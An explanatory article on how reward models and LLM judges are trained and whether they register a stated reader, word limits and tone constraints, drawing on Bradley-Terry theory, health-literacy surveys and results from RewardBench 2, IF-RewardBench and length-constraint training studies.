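# Do reward models register the intended reader and the stated instructions?

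## How reward models are trained, and what makes a response suitable

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a score, a single number meant to track how good the response is. Chatbot developers use it as a stand-in for human judgement because nobody can pay people to rate the millions of answers a language model writes during training. They collect a limited number of human judgements, train the reward model to predict them, and use it to rate the rest. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with ChatGPT, made this approach common. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, last revised in November 2026) describes RLHF as one of several training stages. It follows a stage in which the language model imitates sample answers, and developers now also use a newer stage that rewards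 answers a program can verify, such as the solution to a mathematics problem. RLHF mostly shapes style and other qualities that people notice but find hard to specify, such as whether an explanation suits its reader.

A request to explain high blood pressure to a newly diagnosed patient in fewer than 100 words could receive these two answers. Answer A: "Your blood is pushing too hard on the walls of your blood vessels. Over the years this can harm your heart, brain and kidneys. Take your tablet every day, even when you feel fine." Answer B: "Sustained elevation of arterial pressure, usually primary. First-line agents include thiazide-type diuretics, ACE inhibitors or ARBs, and calcium-channel blockers; investigate secondary causes in resistant cases." Both are accurate and within the word limit, but A is clearly better for the patient. If the request were to explain it to a physician instead,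 B would probably be the better of the same two answers.

### From a choice to a score

Training starts with a rater who sees the prompt and two or more answers and marks which is better. Some interfaces also ask how much better, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers usually discard that rating and keep only which response was chosen and which was rejected. OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early and much-copied RLHF system, had raters rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. Nine ranked answers yield 36 preference pairs. As Lambert points out, "chosen" means only better than the alternative shown. One answer is therefore marked as chosen even if both are too hard for the patient to understand.

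The rater is seldom the intended reader. It is usually a paid annotator or, increasingly, another language model, and neither needs the answer for its own use. Lambert lists as an open question whether the person who wrote a prompt should also judge the answers, since that person may reward flattery. Some recent datasets don't have a rater compare the responses. For Olmo 3, an open language model, the developers took the chosen responses from a large model and the rejected ones from a much smaller model of the same family. The label in such a pair records which model wrote the response, so anything a model learns from these pairs about readers is incidental.

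A reward model is usually an existing language model in which developers have replaced the layer that predicts the next word with one that turns the model's internal state at the last token into a single number. The model processes the prompt and response together as one text, so the words "to a newly diagnosed patient" are part of the input, and the model could in principle use them. The architecture doesn't guarantee that it will, because that depends on whether the training pairs reward the use of context.

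### The Bradley-Terry formula

The link between scores and choices comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write r(x, A) for the score of response A to prompt x. The probability that a rater prefers A to B is then

P(A preferred to B, given x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x, A) − r(x, B))))

Suppose that under the patient prompt answer A scores 2.0 and answer B scores 1.0. The difference is 1.0, and 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that raters would pick A roughly 73 times in 100.

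Training adjusts the network so that the choices raters really made become more probable. For each pair, the loss (the quantity that training drives down) is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded choice:

loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected, given x)

| Chosen score minus rejected score | Predicted probability of the recorded choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
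| −1.0 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

A pair that the network ranks in the wrong order produces a large loss and a large change to the network's weights. Once the preferred response scores 3 points higher than the other, the pair has almost no further effect on the weights.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to both leaves the probability at 0.73. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that the added amount can vary from prompt to prompt without changing any prediction, so the raw score is not an absolute measure of worth. To tell whether a reward model has registered the reader, we therefore need to compare answers A and B under each prompt. If A scores higher for the patient and B scores higher for the physician, the model has registered the reader.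 A's scores alone can't show this. If A scores 2.0 under the patient prompt and 0.5 under the physician prompt, every response to the physician prompt might score 1.5 lower for reasons unrelated to suitability, and training on pairs would never correct that. Similarly, a model has registered a word limit if it scores an answer that breaks the limit below one that keeps it under the same prompt.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when raters disagree, the scores that minimise the loss reproduce the proportions in which raters choose, provided that some set of scores can do so and the network is flexible enough to express it. If no set of scores can, training settles on the closest available fit, with more weight on pairs that occur often in the data. Suppose a prompt asks about high blood pressure without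 naming a reader, and 70 of 100 raters prefer response A to response B. The best-fitting gap between the two scores is log(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. Because each response gets a single score, the gap would be the same whether every rater was mildly inclined towards A or 70 were patients who needed A and 30 were physicians who needed B.

Most of this follows from four assumptions that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists: preferences run in a consistent order, a single number determines them, only the gap between two scores matters, and it makes no difference which rater judged which pair. The guide adds that real data often violate these assumptions. The last assumption is the weakest when readers have different needs, because the preferred response then depends on who is judging. Stating the intended reader in the prompt partly solves this problem, since the formula allows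 a separate ordering of responses for every prompt.

### What happens to the score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N. A language model writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. This leaves the language model's weights unchanged, but developers can also train the model on the winning responses, which is called rejection sampling. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. This fits the argument in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, 2024) that a reward model needs to rank responses correctly and that the Bradley-Terry formula is just one way to do that. A drawback is that best-of-N ignores disagreement among raters. If 70 in 100 raters prefer A to B, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.85 under Bradley-Terry, best-of-N still picks A over B every time.

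Reinforcement learning is more gradual. The language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm changes the language model's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. A penalty keeps the model near its starting point; without one, it tends to drift towards odd text that scores well. Lambert shows that, in the ideal end point of this process, the probability of each response is its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β), then rescaled so that the total is one. Here r is the response's score and β is the strength of the penalty. If the model used to write A and B equally often and A scores 0.85 higher, then with β at 0.5 it ends up writing A about five times as often as B. With β at 0.1 the ratio is close to 4,800. The size of the gap therefore matters here as well as its sign, and a modest preference among raters can become something the model does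 almost every time.

### Reward models and LLM judges

A general language model can also score responses, and is then called an LLM judge. The judge receives the prompt, one or more responses and written instructions for judging, and returns a verdict, often after a few sentences of reasoning. The term "reward model" sometimes includes judges. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, counts them as "generative" reward models, alongside the "scalar" kind trained on pairs, and also describes hybrids that produce both a critique and a number. "Dedicated reward model" is a clearer name for the network trained on pairs when it needs to be distinguished from a judge.

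A dedicated reward model scores one response at a time, and because its output is a number, its rankings can never be circular. A language model used as a judge can rate responses singly or compare several at once, and the two methods may give different results. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a test of reward models, tried both methods with each judge and reported the better result. A judge can also be given instructions in plain language, such as to consider whether a frightened patient would follow the text. With a dedicated reward model, the intended reader can be named only in the prompt that accompanies the response, and the model's training has already determined how much that affects the score.

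The instructions given to judges often don't mention the intended reader. An influential template, written for the chat evaluation MT-Bench and reprinted by Lambert, tells the judge to choose the assistant that better follows the user's instructions and answers the question, considering helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. Under this template, a patient is considered only if the user mentioned one, and two of the six criteria, depth and level of detail, tend to favour answer B. Developers also use judges to label preference pairs, so dedicated reward models trained on those labels can pick up this kind of bias.

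### Three meanings of "suitable"

So far "better for the patient" has done duty for several different things, and they need different evidence.

A response can be suitable because it obeys the stated constraints. A short program can check some of these, such as the limit of 100 words or an example from Malik and colleagues, "Answer without the letter u". Others, like a reassuring tone, need a judge of some kind. Answers A and B both pass the word limit, so counting words does not distinguish them.

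A response can also be suitable because it matches what the reader says they like. One patient might want three blunt sentences, while another wants the mechanism and the statistics. The reader is the judge of this kind of suitability, and the evidence is a rating, a choice or a stated profile. Preference pairs come closest to capturing it, but they record the rater's preferences rather than the intended reader's.

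A response can also be suitable because the reader understands it and can act on it. The patient who reads answer A should be able to say afterwards whether to skip the tablet on a good day. Whether readers like a response is poor evidence of this, because a person may enjoy a warm, thorough explanation and still come away with the wrong idea about the dose, perhaps without knowing it. A comprehension test, in which actual readers answer questions that have right answers, settles the matter. Raters who compare two texts side by side do not provide that information unless somebody checks what they understood.

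### How well people read about health

Health is a useful field for studying the third meaning because researchers have measured readers' health literacy. The US government's Office of Disease Prevention and Health Promotion (ODPHP) gives the official definition in *Health Literacy in Healthy People 2030*. It defines personal health literacy as the degree to which people can find, understand and use information and services to make health decisions for themselves and others. Because the definition includes use, a patient who can repeat advice but cannot apply it does not fully meet it.

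*The Health Literacy of America's Adults* (Kutner, Greenberg and colleagues, 2006) reports a 2003 survey that gave US adults practical tasks and sorted them into four levels by health literacy. Fifty-three per cent reached Intermediate, the second-highest level, while 22 per cent were at Basic and 14 per cent at Below Basic. The CDC still describes this as the only national data on health literacy skills. *U.S. Adults Score on Par With International Average in Literacy Skills* (2024), from the federal education statistics agency NCES, reports that the share of adults at the lowest levels of general literacy rose from 19 per cent in 2017 to 28 per cent in 2023. That survey did not test health material, but a person who struggles with ordinary text is unlikely to do better with a leaflet on diuretics.

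Newer health figures come from other countries or from local samples. *Health literacy in Korea*, based on a 2023 national survey, found adequate health literacy in 60.4 per cent of adults and 36 per cent of those aged 70 or over. *Health literacy in primary care users from six Spanish autonomous communities* found that, of 920 people who attended clinics between June 2025 and January 2026, 30 per cent had problematic and 7 per cent inadequate health literacy. HealthDay's *Limited Health Literacy Common in Middle-Aged Primary Care Patients* (2026) reports that 13.2 per cent of 942 middle-aged patients in Chicago had low health literacy and 19.3 per cent had marginal health literacy. A systematic review, *Health literacy in healthy adults*, pooled 16 studies and put inadequate health literacy at 48.5 per cent, but noted that the field has no agreed standard instrument. The percentages should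 not be ranked against each other, because the studies measured health literacy differently. The Spanish questionnaire, for example, asks people how easy they find various tasks, whereas the American survey had them do the tasks. Still, at least a large minority in every sample would have trouble with answer B.

The US National Institutes of Health recommends that patient materials be written at or below a sixth-grade reading level, roughly that of a child of eleven or twelve. Published materials are much harder to read than this. In *Enhancing the Readability of Online Patient Education Materials Using Large Language Models*, Will, Gupta and colleagues (2025) took 20 pages from each of three American charities and found average grades of 10.7 for heart disease, 10.0 for cancer and 9.6 for stroke. Such grades come from readability formulas, such as Flesch-Kincaid, which estimate a text's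 difficulty from surface counts like sentence and word length.

Text written at a low grade level can still mislead the reader. Will and colleagues also asked three mid-2024 chatbots to rewrite the pages at fifth-grade level, and checked the results for accuracy. One original page said that small growths in the milk ducts of the breast "can be painful". Claude 3.5 Sonnet's version said that these bumps "won't hurt you", which is easy for a patient to understand but wrong.

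## Constraints a program can check, in RewardBench 2

Constraints that a short program can check are the cleanest place to start, because the right answer doesn't depend on a rater's taste. RewardBench 2, which Malik and colleagues released in June 2025, tests such constraints in a subset called Precise Instruction Following, which doesn't cover constraints of tone or situation. The benchmark's other five subsets cover factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers.

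### How the subset works

Each of the 160 items begins with a prompt that a real user typed to a chatbot. Malik and colleagues chose previously unreleased prompts so that they were unlikely to be in reward models' training data. They added one constraint to each prompt from the list behind IFBench, a test of how well language models follow instructions, and checked by hand that the constraint suited the prompt. A rule about naming variables, for example, makes sense only for a programming question. Five strong models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then wrote responses, and a verifier function (a small program that tests for one constraint) separated the responses that met the constraint from those that didn't.

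Each finished item has four responses to the same prompt, one that follows the constraint and three that break it. The reward model scores all four and passes if it gives the highest score to the response that follows the constraint. A model that scored at random would pass 25 per cent of items.

Such a test is hard to build because obeying a constraint can make a response worse. The answer written for the patient in the earlier example has 34 words and the one for the physician has 25. A limit of 30 words would rule out the patient's answer and leave one that the patient can't follow, and people could reasonably disagree about which is better. Malik and colleagues took three precautions against this. They used responses from a single language model within each item, so that general quality would be similar. They dropped the harshest constraints, such as a rule that successive words start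 with successive letters of the alphabet. They also read every item to confirm that obeying the constraint had not spoiled the response. Because of these precautions, the subset can't show what a reward model does when the response that obeys the constraint is worse in other ways.

### One item worked through

One prompt asks for the root meaning of "politics" and adds, "Please use an emoji at the end of every sentence." All four responses open with nearly the same sentence, which traces the word to the Greek *politikos*. One rejected response has three sentences and three emojis, but all the emojis come after the last sentence.

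To reject it, a scorer has to check for an emoji at the end of each sentence and let a single missing one outweigh everything else. Counting emojis isn't enough, because there are as many emojis as sentences. For "Answer without the letter u", the scorer has to search every word, and the patient's answer would fail at once, on "Your". For a word limit, it has to count the words and compare the total with the number in the prompt.

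These steps are trivial for a program but awkward for a reward model, because language models process text as tokens, often whole words or parts of words, and don't receive individual letters directly. A dedicated reward model must also finish the search or count internally before it outputs its score, whereas an LLM judge can write the sentences out and check them one by one.

The four responses are about equally fluent and accurate, so those qualities don't help a reward model pick out the one that meets the constraint. Suppose that meeting the constraint adds half a point to a response's score, while small differences in wording make scores vary with a standard deviation of one point. If that variation is normally distributed, the response that meets the constraint scores highest about 40 per cent of the time. A reward model can therefore register a constraint to some degree and still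 fail most items.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Many of the leading models of June 2025 scored at about that level. The table shows some of Malik and colleagues' results, in per cent, with two other subsets for comparison.

| Model | Type | Checkable constraints | Safety | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Dedicated | 66.3 | 96.7 | 98.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LLM judge | 61.9 | 88.1 | 80.5 |
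| Gemini 2.5 Flash | LLM judge | 57.5 | 90.9 | 84.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | LLM judge | 54.4 | 90.3 | 92.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Dedicated | 50.0 | 94.0 | 96.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Dedicated | 42.5 | 93.3 | 96.2 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Dedicated | 41.9 | 96.4 | 90.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | LLM judge | 41.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | Dedicated | 37.2 | 95.8 | 95.4 |

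All 21 models in the full table scored lowest on checkable constraints, one of the six subsets. Eighteen of them still scored above 40 per cent, although the paper's introduction puts leading models below that. The subset has only 160 items, so each score has a margin of error of seven or eight points either way. Chance could easily explain the gap between Skywork's model and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but almost certainly not the gap between either of them and Claude Opus 4.

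The leader, Skywork's newer reward model, has 8 billion parameters and beat models several times larger, so size does not explain the ranking. Skywork's earlier model, also built on Llama 3.1 8B, did nearly as well on safety and staying on topic but scored 24 points lower on constraints. The improvement must have come mostly from how Skywork trained the newer model.

Malik and colleagues also trained 120 reward models, varying the starting model, the preference data and the training settings. They reported the best result for each pairing of starting model and data, and these ranged from 31.9 to 45.0 per cent on checkable constraints. Larger models had no advantage. A reward model built on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 41.9, while the 8B version trained on the same data scored 44.4. Starting from the instruction-tuned model instead of the raw base model raised the score from 36.2 to 44.4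 for both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The effect of the data was less consistent. Qwen scored 31.9 with either of two preference datasets and 44.4 with both together, while Llama reached 45.0 with one of them alone.

Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) report newer scores for LLM judges in *Beyond Rubrics*. They used 100 of the 160 items to develop a short written guide for the judge, covering how to compare responses and which criteria to put first, and tested judges on the other 60. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 45.0 per cent without guidance, 56.7 when it first wrote a rubric (a list of criteria) for each prompt, and 76.1 with the guide. Its weights were the same throughout, so it must have been able to check many of these constraints already, but had not based its verdicts on them. The much smaller Qwen3-8B rose only from 30.0 to 42.8, which suggests that it often could not check them.

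Some of DeepSeek's gain may be specific to this test. In this subset, a response that breaks the constraint always loses, and a guide developed from 100 such items can pass that rule on to the judge. The same paper reports an even higher score, 89.9 per cent, for a fine-tuned 8B judge with a guide, but that must be an error, because the average in the same row implies a score of about 59.

### An earlier test with pairs

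Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, had already found weak results with a different design. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, includes prompts from IFEval, an older collection of instructions that a program can check. Four language models each wrote 32 responses per prompt, and IFEval's checkers marked every response right or wrong. Frick and colleagues discarded prompts that were almost always or almost never answered correctly, and formed pairs of one correct and one incorrect response from the same model, so random choice would be right 50 per cent of the time.

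The dedicated reward models tested, all from 2024 or earlier, chose correctly in 54 to 64 per cent of IFEval pairs, and the LLM judges in 56 to 58 per cent. A baseline that chose by length alone was correct in 52 per cent. All of these reward models did better on mathematics than on IFEval (Athene-RM-70B, for example, scored 79 per cent against 62) and worse on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where they scored 53 to 59 per cent.

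A score of 64 per cent on pairs is about as good as 40 per cent on RewardBench 2, where the obedient response has to beat three rivals instead of one. In the example above, where obeying adds half a point, the obedient response beats a single rival 64 per cent of the time and beats all three rivals about 40 per cent of the time. The two benchmarks use different prompts, constraints and responses, so their agreement is fairly good evidence that most reward models of 2024 and early 2025 gave checkable constraints some weight, but not much.

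### What a good score predicts

Developers care about these scores mainly as a guide to how a reward model will perform in use. To test this for best-of-N, Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses to prompts from seven standard tests. The models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the average quality of the responses they chose. Among the benchmark's subsets, factual accuracy had the highest correlation. The correlation was weaker on IFEval, whose results also tracked those of the other six tests less closely. Overall skill at picking good responses thus seems to be a poorer guide to skill at picking responses that follow instructions.

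Benchmark scores tracked results less closely in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained one language model, Tulu 3 8B, with 17 different reward models. It averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training. Reward models built on Tulu and trained on similar prompts raised the average to about 60, whether their own benchmark scores were near 50 or near 68. Three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores of the 17 and did best at best-of-N, yet they raised the average only to between 54.5 and 56.4. Llama-based reward models were also among the strongest on checkable constraints, so a developer who chose by that subset would have picked a reward model that improved Tulu relatively little.

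In a similar experiment, Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to train one copy each of Llama 3.1 8B, then collected 12,190 votes from users who compared the copies' answers without knowing which copy wrote which. In the published figures, the correlation between a reward model's IFEval score and the rating of the copy it trained is only about 0.16. Nine models are too few to settle much, and most users probably weren't setting word limits. But a reward model can evidently produce a highly rated copy without being good at detecting constraints. Developers who want a model to follow such constraints can also skip the reward model and use the checking program's result as the reward.

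### Stated word limits

Length is a special case among checkable constraints because many reward models score longer responses higher even when nobody has asked for length. These models must therefore have some internal measure of length. In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models can apply that measure to a stated limit.

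The researchers trained six reward models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on pairs from OpenAssistant, a public dataset of human-ranked answers. For the test, GPT-4o rewrote good answers at different lengths while keeping the meaning. They then set a limit between the lengths of two versions, so that only one met it. The reward models picked that version 49 to 53 per cent of the time, where chance is 50.

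Another experiment, by Cai and colleagues, helps to explain why. They replaced the prompt in ordinary pairs with the words "empty prompt" or with an unrelated prompt from elsewhere in the data, and the reward models still preferred the same response in 85 to 92 per cent of pairs. If a model's choice hardly depends on the question, a word limit attached to the question is unlikely to change it. These were small models that agreed with human rankings in only 56 to 64 per cent of ordinary pairs, so the leading models on RewardBench 2 may well use the prompt more.

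Removing a reward model's preference for longer answers doesn't teach it to follow length limits. Cai and colleagues also tried ODIN, an existing method that separates length from quality during training, and two small reward models trained with it scored 50 and 55 per cent on the limit test. *One Bias After Another* (2026) also reports overcorrection in reward models that developers had trained to have no length bias.

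### Teaching the limit with reversed pairs

Preference pairs can teach a model to follow a word limit if the limit decides which response is preferred. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, Yuan, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) built such pairs from ordinary ones, a method they call length-instruction fine-tuning (LIFT). Suppose the chosen response has 150 words and the rejected one has 90. LIFT makes one copy of the pair with a limit of 160 words in the prompt. Both responses meet it, so the labels stay the same. In another copy, the limit is a random number between 90 and 150, say 120. The 150-word response now breaks the limit, so the 90-word response becomes the chosen one. This is a preference reversal, in which changing only the prompt swaps which response is better. If the chosen response is already the shorter one, no maximum limit can reverse the pair, and LIFT keeps its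 labels.

Yuan and colleagues used the new pairs to train language models by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs without a separate reward model. They tested on 802 prompts, setting each limit at the length of the shortest answer from three strong models. Even GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) exceeded 49.3 per cent of these limits. Llama 2 70B exceeded 65.8 per cent after training on ordinary pairs and 7.1 per cent after LIFT. Its win rate against a baseline that always met the limit rose from 4.6 to 13.6 per cent, partly because any response over the limit lost automatically. The LIFT model still broke fewer than 10 per cent of limits when the researchers cut them to as little as a tenth of their original size. However, all the limits used one fixed sentence, so the experiment doesn't show how the model would treat "keep it brief".

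Cai and colleagues then applied an extended version of LIFT, with minimum as well as maximum lengths, to reward models. Scores on the limit test rose from chance to between 84 and 95 per cent. They warn that this makes the models worse at judging content, which they measured with pairs in which length does not indicate the better answer. Their results only partly support the warning. Of twelve reward models trained on variants of LIFT, six judged content worse than the ordinary reward model and six better. The only large drops were for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, whose score fell from 59.0 per cent to as low as 50.3.

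### Holding the response fixed and changing the prompt

Their alternative, the response-conditioned Bradley-Terry model, compares one response under two prompts, where ordinary training compares two responses under one prompt. Take the request to explain high blood pressure to a patient, with no word limit, and call it x. Let x₂₀ be the same request with a limit of 20 words. The patient's answer, A, has 34 words, so it fits x and breaks the limit in x₂₀. Training pushes up the probability

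P(x preferred to x₂₀, given A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x, A) − r(x₂₀, A))))

so that A scores higher without the limit than with it. The method treats rejected responses the opposite way. The physician's answer, B, has 25 words and would satisfy a limit of 40, so training pushes its score under the 40-word request above its score under x.

The response is identical on both sides of each comparison, so its fluency and length can't explain which side should score higher. The model can reduce its loss only by using the prompt. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training never makes this comparison, so the general level of scores can drift from one prompt to another.

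Both types of comparison are necessary. When Cai and colleagues trained with only one of them, scores on the limit test fell to between 33 and 46 per cent, below chance. A model trained only on cases like A learned that any limit lowers the score, whether or not the response meets it. Reward models trained on both types and the ordinary pairs did well on limits and on content. The table gives the range across models, in per cent; chance is 50 in both columns.

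| Training data | Picks the response that meets the limit | Picks the better content when length gives no clue |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 49–53 | 54–61 |
| Ordinary pairs plus LIFT-style pairs | 84–95 | 50–63 |
| Ordinary pairs plus response-conditioned pairs | 85–93 | 70–73 |

Cai and colleagues also tested how scores change as the length limit rises. They kept two responses fixed, a better short one and a worse long one, and raised the maximum length step by step. At first both responses break the limit, then only the long one does, and finally neither does. The gap between their scores should widen when only the long response breaks the limit, then return to its starting value when neither does. This happened with response-conditioned training, but with LIFT-style training the gap widened and didn't return to its starting value.

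The difference was much larger when Cai and colleagues trained language models on the two kinds of data with DPO. After LIFT-style training, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B met 98.8 per cent of maximum limits by writing responses that averaged fewer than 7 words, when the average limit was about 180. GPT-4o judged these responses better than the starting model's in 0.25 per cent of comparisons. The response-conditioned version met 94.5 per cent of the limits with an average of 119 words and won 65 per cent of its comparisons. Reversed pairs don't always shorten responses this much. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, which used only maximum limits, the LIFT models' responses averaged between 135 and 161 words.

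## Constraints of tone and situation, in IF-RewardBench

A program can check a word limit but not whether a tone is reassuring, so testing constraints like tone requires people to judge the responses. Wen, Niu and colleagues built such a test, *IF-RewardBench*, and released it in March 2026. It has 842 instructions and 6,011 responses from 16 language models, and it sorts constraints into seven categories. Two of these, Style and Situation, come closest to covering whether a response suits its reader.

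### How the researchers built it

IF-RewardBench takes 538 of its instructions from existing instruction-following benchmarks and 204 from real use of chatbots. A language model produced the remaining 100 by adding constraints to simpler user requests. Of the 842 instructions, 393 are single requests, 202 come at the end of a longer conversation, and 247 include a system prompt (standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation). The average instruction has 5.4 constraints, probably more than most users would set, because the researchers deliberately selected complex ones.

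For each instruction, one language model wrote all eight responses, a precaution that Malik and colleagues also took in RewardBench 2. Programs checked the responses to 218 of the instructions. For the rest, two annotators from a group of 22 students and graduates decided independently whether each response satisfied each constraint. An inspector then reviewed every disagreement and about a third of the other cases. Any omission or error counted as breaking the constraint. In the finished benchmark, responses satisfy 74.6 per cent of their constraints.

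### Where a stated audience fits

IF-RewardBench has seven categories of constraint: Numerical, Format, Content, Linguistic, Style, Situation and Action. Style covers genre, emotion, tone and narrative perspective, so a request for a reassuring tone is a Style constraint. Situation covers a scenario or persona that the model must adopt. In the paper's three examples, the model must be Churchill near the end of the Second World War, live in a world where gravity fluctuates during the day, or be an elderly person with Alzheimer's disease. All three specify who or where the model is without mentioning who will read the response.

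A stated audience therefore has no main category of its own. It may be among the 54 subcategories, which the paper doesn't name. Wen and colleagues merged these from earlier benchmarks, which classify audiences differently. *InFoBench* (2024) puts audience under style, together with tone, and gives "a young audience" as an example. In *FollowBench* (2023), situation includes facts about the user, such as having a small child at home. *XIFBench* (2025) limits situation to setting, role, period and purpose, and its annotator guidelines treat suitability for teenagers as a matter of content. *EIFBENCH* (2025), which was not part of the merger, lists audience under situation.

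The words "to a newly diagnosed patient" could thus count as Style, Situation or Content. The Situation results mostly concern whether a judge can tell that a response stays in role. Judging whether a text suits its reader is a related task, since both require the judge to infer from a short description what the text should be like. But the Situation results are only indirect evidence of how well judges do that task.

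### Ranking responses that have several constraints

When an instruction has several constraints, one response may do better on tone and another on length. Wen and colleagues therefore use Pareto dominance, under which one response counts as better than another only if it does at least as well on every constraint and better on at least one.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the benchmark with four responses to an instruction to write a meaningful sentence of at least eight words using no more than ten different letters, and to list the letters used.

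| Response | Meaningful | Eight words or more | Ten letters or fewer | Lists the letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I see three green trees in the street", with a list | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "The small cat sleeps on the warm mat", with a list | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| "She sees bees at the tree" | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| "The brown fox is runing" | Arguably | No | No | No |

The trees sentence dominates the other three. The cat and bees sentences both dominate the fox sentence, whether or not we excuse its spelling. Neither the cat nor the bees sentence dominates the other, because the cat sentence uses too many letters and the bees sentence is too short. Five of the six pairs therefore have a definite order.

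Kendall correlation measures how well a judge's ranking matches those pairs. In its simplest form, it is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total. Suppose a judge ranks the cat sentence first, then trees, bees and fox. It has four of the five pairs (80 per cent) right and one wrong, so its correlation is (4 − 1) / 5 = 0.6. A perfect ranking gets 1, random rankings average 0, and a fully reversed ranking gets −1. The benchmark uses Kendall's τ-b, a version that also adjusts for tied scores.

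Dropping pairs like cat and bees makes the labels more reliable, but it also excludes trade-offs, so the benchmark can't show whether a reward model would prefer a reassuring answer that exceeds the word limit to a cold one that stays within it.

### Judging each constraint and judging the whole

Wen and colleagues tested judges in two ways. In the first test, an LLM judge received a human-corrected checklist of the constraints and decided whether the response satisfied each one. The response's score was the share of constraints it satisfied. The second test had no checklist. LLM judges compared every pair of responses, and the researchers converted the results into ratings with the Elo system used in chess. Dedicated reward models could take only this second test, because they give each response a single score.

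The table shows Kendall correlations for some of the 22 models tested. A dash means that the paper reports no result.

| Judge | Type | Each constraint | Whole response | Whole response, system prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | – | 0.755 | – | – |
| Gemini-3-Pro | LLM judge | 0.609 | – | – |
| Gemini-3-Flash | LLM judge | 0.572 | 0.513 | 0.489 |
| GPT-5-mini | LLM judge | 0.519 | 0.456 | 0.410 |
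| GLM-4.6 | LLM judge | 0.422 | 0.270 | 0.189 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | LLM judge | 0.395 | 0.288 | 0.208 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | LLM judge | 0.238 | 0.054 | −0.062 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Dedicated | – | 0.133 | 0.039 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Dedicated | – | 0.124 | 0.054 |

On whole responses, Gemini-3-Flash ordered roughly 76 per cent of pairs correctly. The best dedicated reward model, the same Skywork model that led RewardBench 2 on checkable constraints, ordered roughly 57 per cent correctly, and a dedicated reward model nearly nine times its size did no better. LLM judges did not always do well either, and Llama-3.3-70B scored only 0.054. Three reward models that produce written judgements instead of a bare score scored only 0.020 to 0.072.

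Every LLM judge in the table with scores on both tasks did worse overall on whole responses than with the checklist. Wen and colleagues suggest that judges have trouble finding the constraints in a complex instruction on their own. For strong judges, this seems to depend on where the constraints are. On single requests, Gemini-3-Flash scored 0.589 for whole responses and 0.561 with the checklist, and GPT-5-mini's two scores were almost equal. Their lower overall scores on whole responses came from conversations and system prompts, where a constraint may be far from the latest request. Llama-3.3-70B did worse without the checklist even on single requests, where its score fell from 0.202 to 0.098. The checklist may not account for the whole difference, because LLM judges saw two responses side by side only in the whole-response task.

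People also seem to judge more consistently when they take constraints one at a time. In an experiment reported in *InFoBench*, three experts gave responses to 50 instructions an overall score from 1 to 5, then answered a yes-or-no question about each requirement. From each set of answers, the researchers worked out which of two responses each expert preferred. Agreement between the experts, measured by kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.28 with overall scores and 0.53 with the separate questions. The experts always gave the overall score first, so part of the improvement may come from having already read the responses.

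Written reasoning helped GLM-4.6 mainly when it judged constraints separately. Turning off its reasoning mode lowered its score from 0.422 to 0.284 on separate constraints, but only from 0.270 to 0.253 on whole responses. Both drops were slight for Qwen-3-32B, a smaller model.

### Constraints in a system prompt

Most of the drop in Skywork's score on system prompts, to 0.039, comes from 50 instructions in which the system prompt and the user contradict each other. In one, the system prompt demands a single sentence in double quotation marks, and the user asks for at least two sentences in single quotation marks. The benchmark counts the response that obeys the system prompt as better. Developers often describe their users in a system prompt, but these conflicts make the low score weaker evidence that Skywork handles such descriptions badly.

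Skywork's model scored −0.489 on this group, so it rated the response that followed the user higher in about three-quarters of pairs. If every instruction counts equally in the average, it scored about 0.17 on the other 197 instructions with system prompts, between its scores for single requests (0.153) and conversations (0.205). Unless the user asks for something different, then, it appears to give a constraint in the system prompt about the same small weight as one elsewhere.

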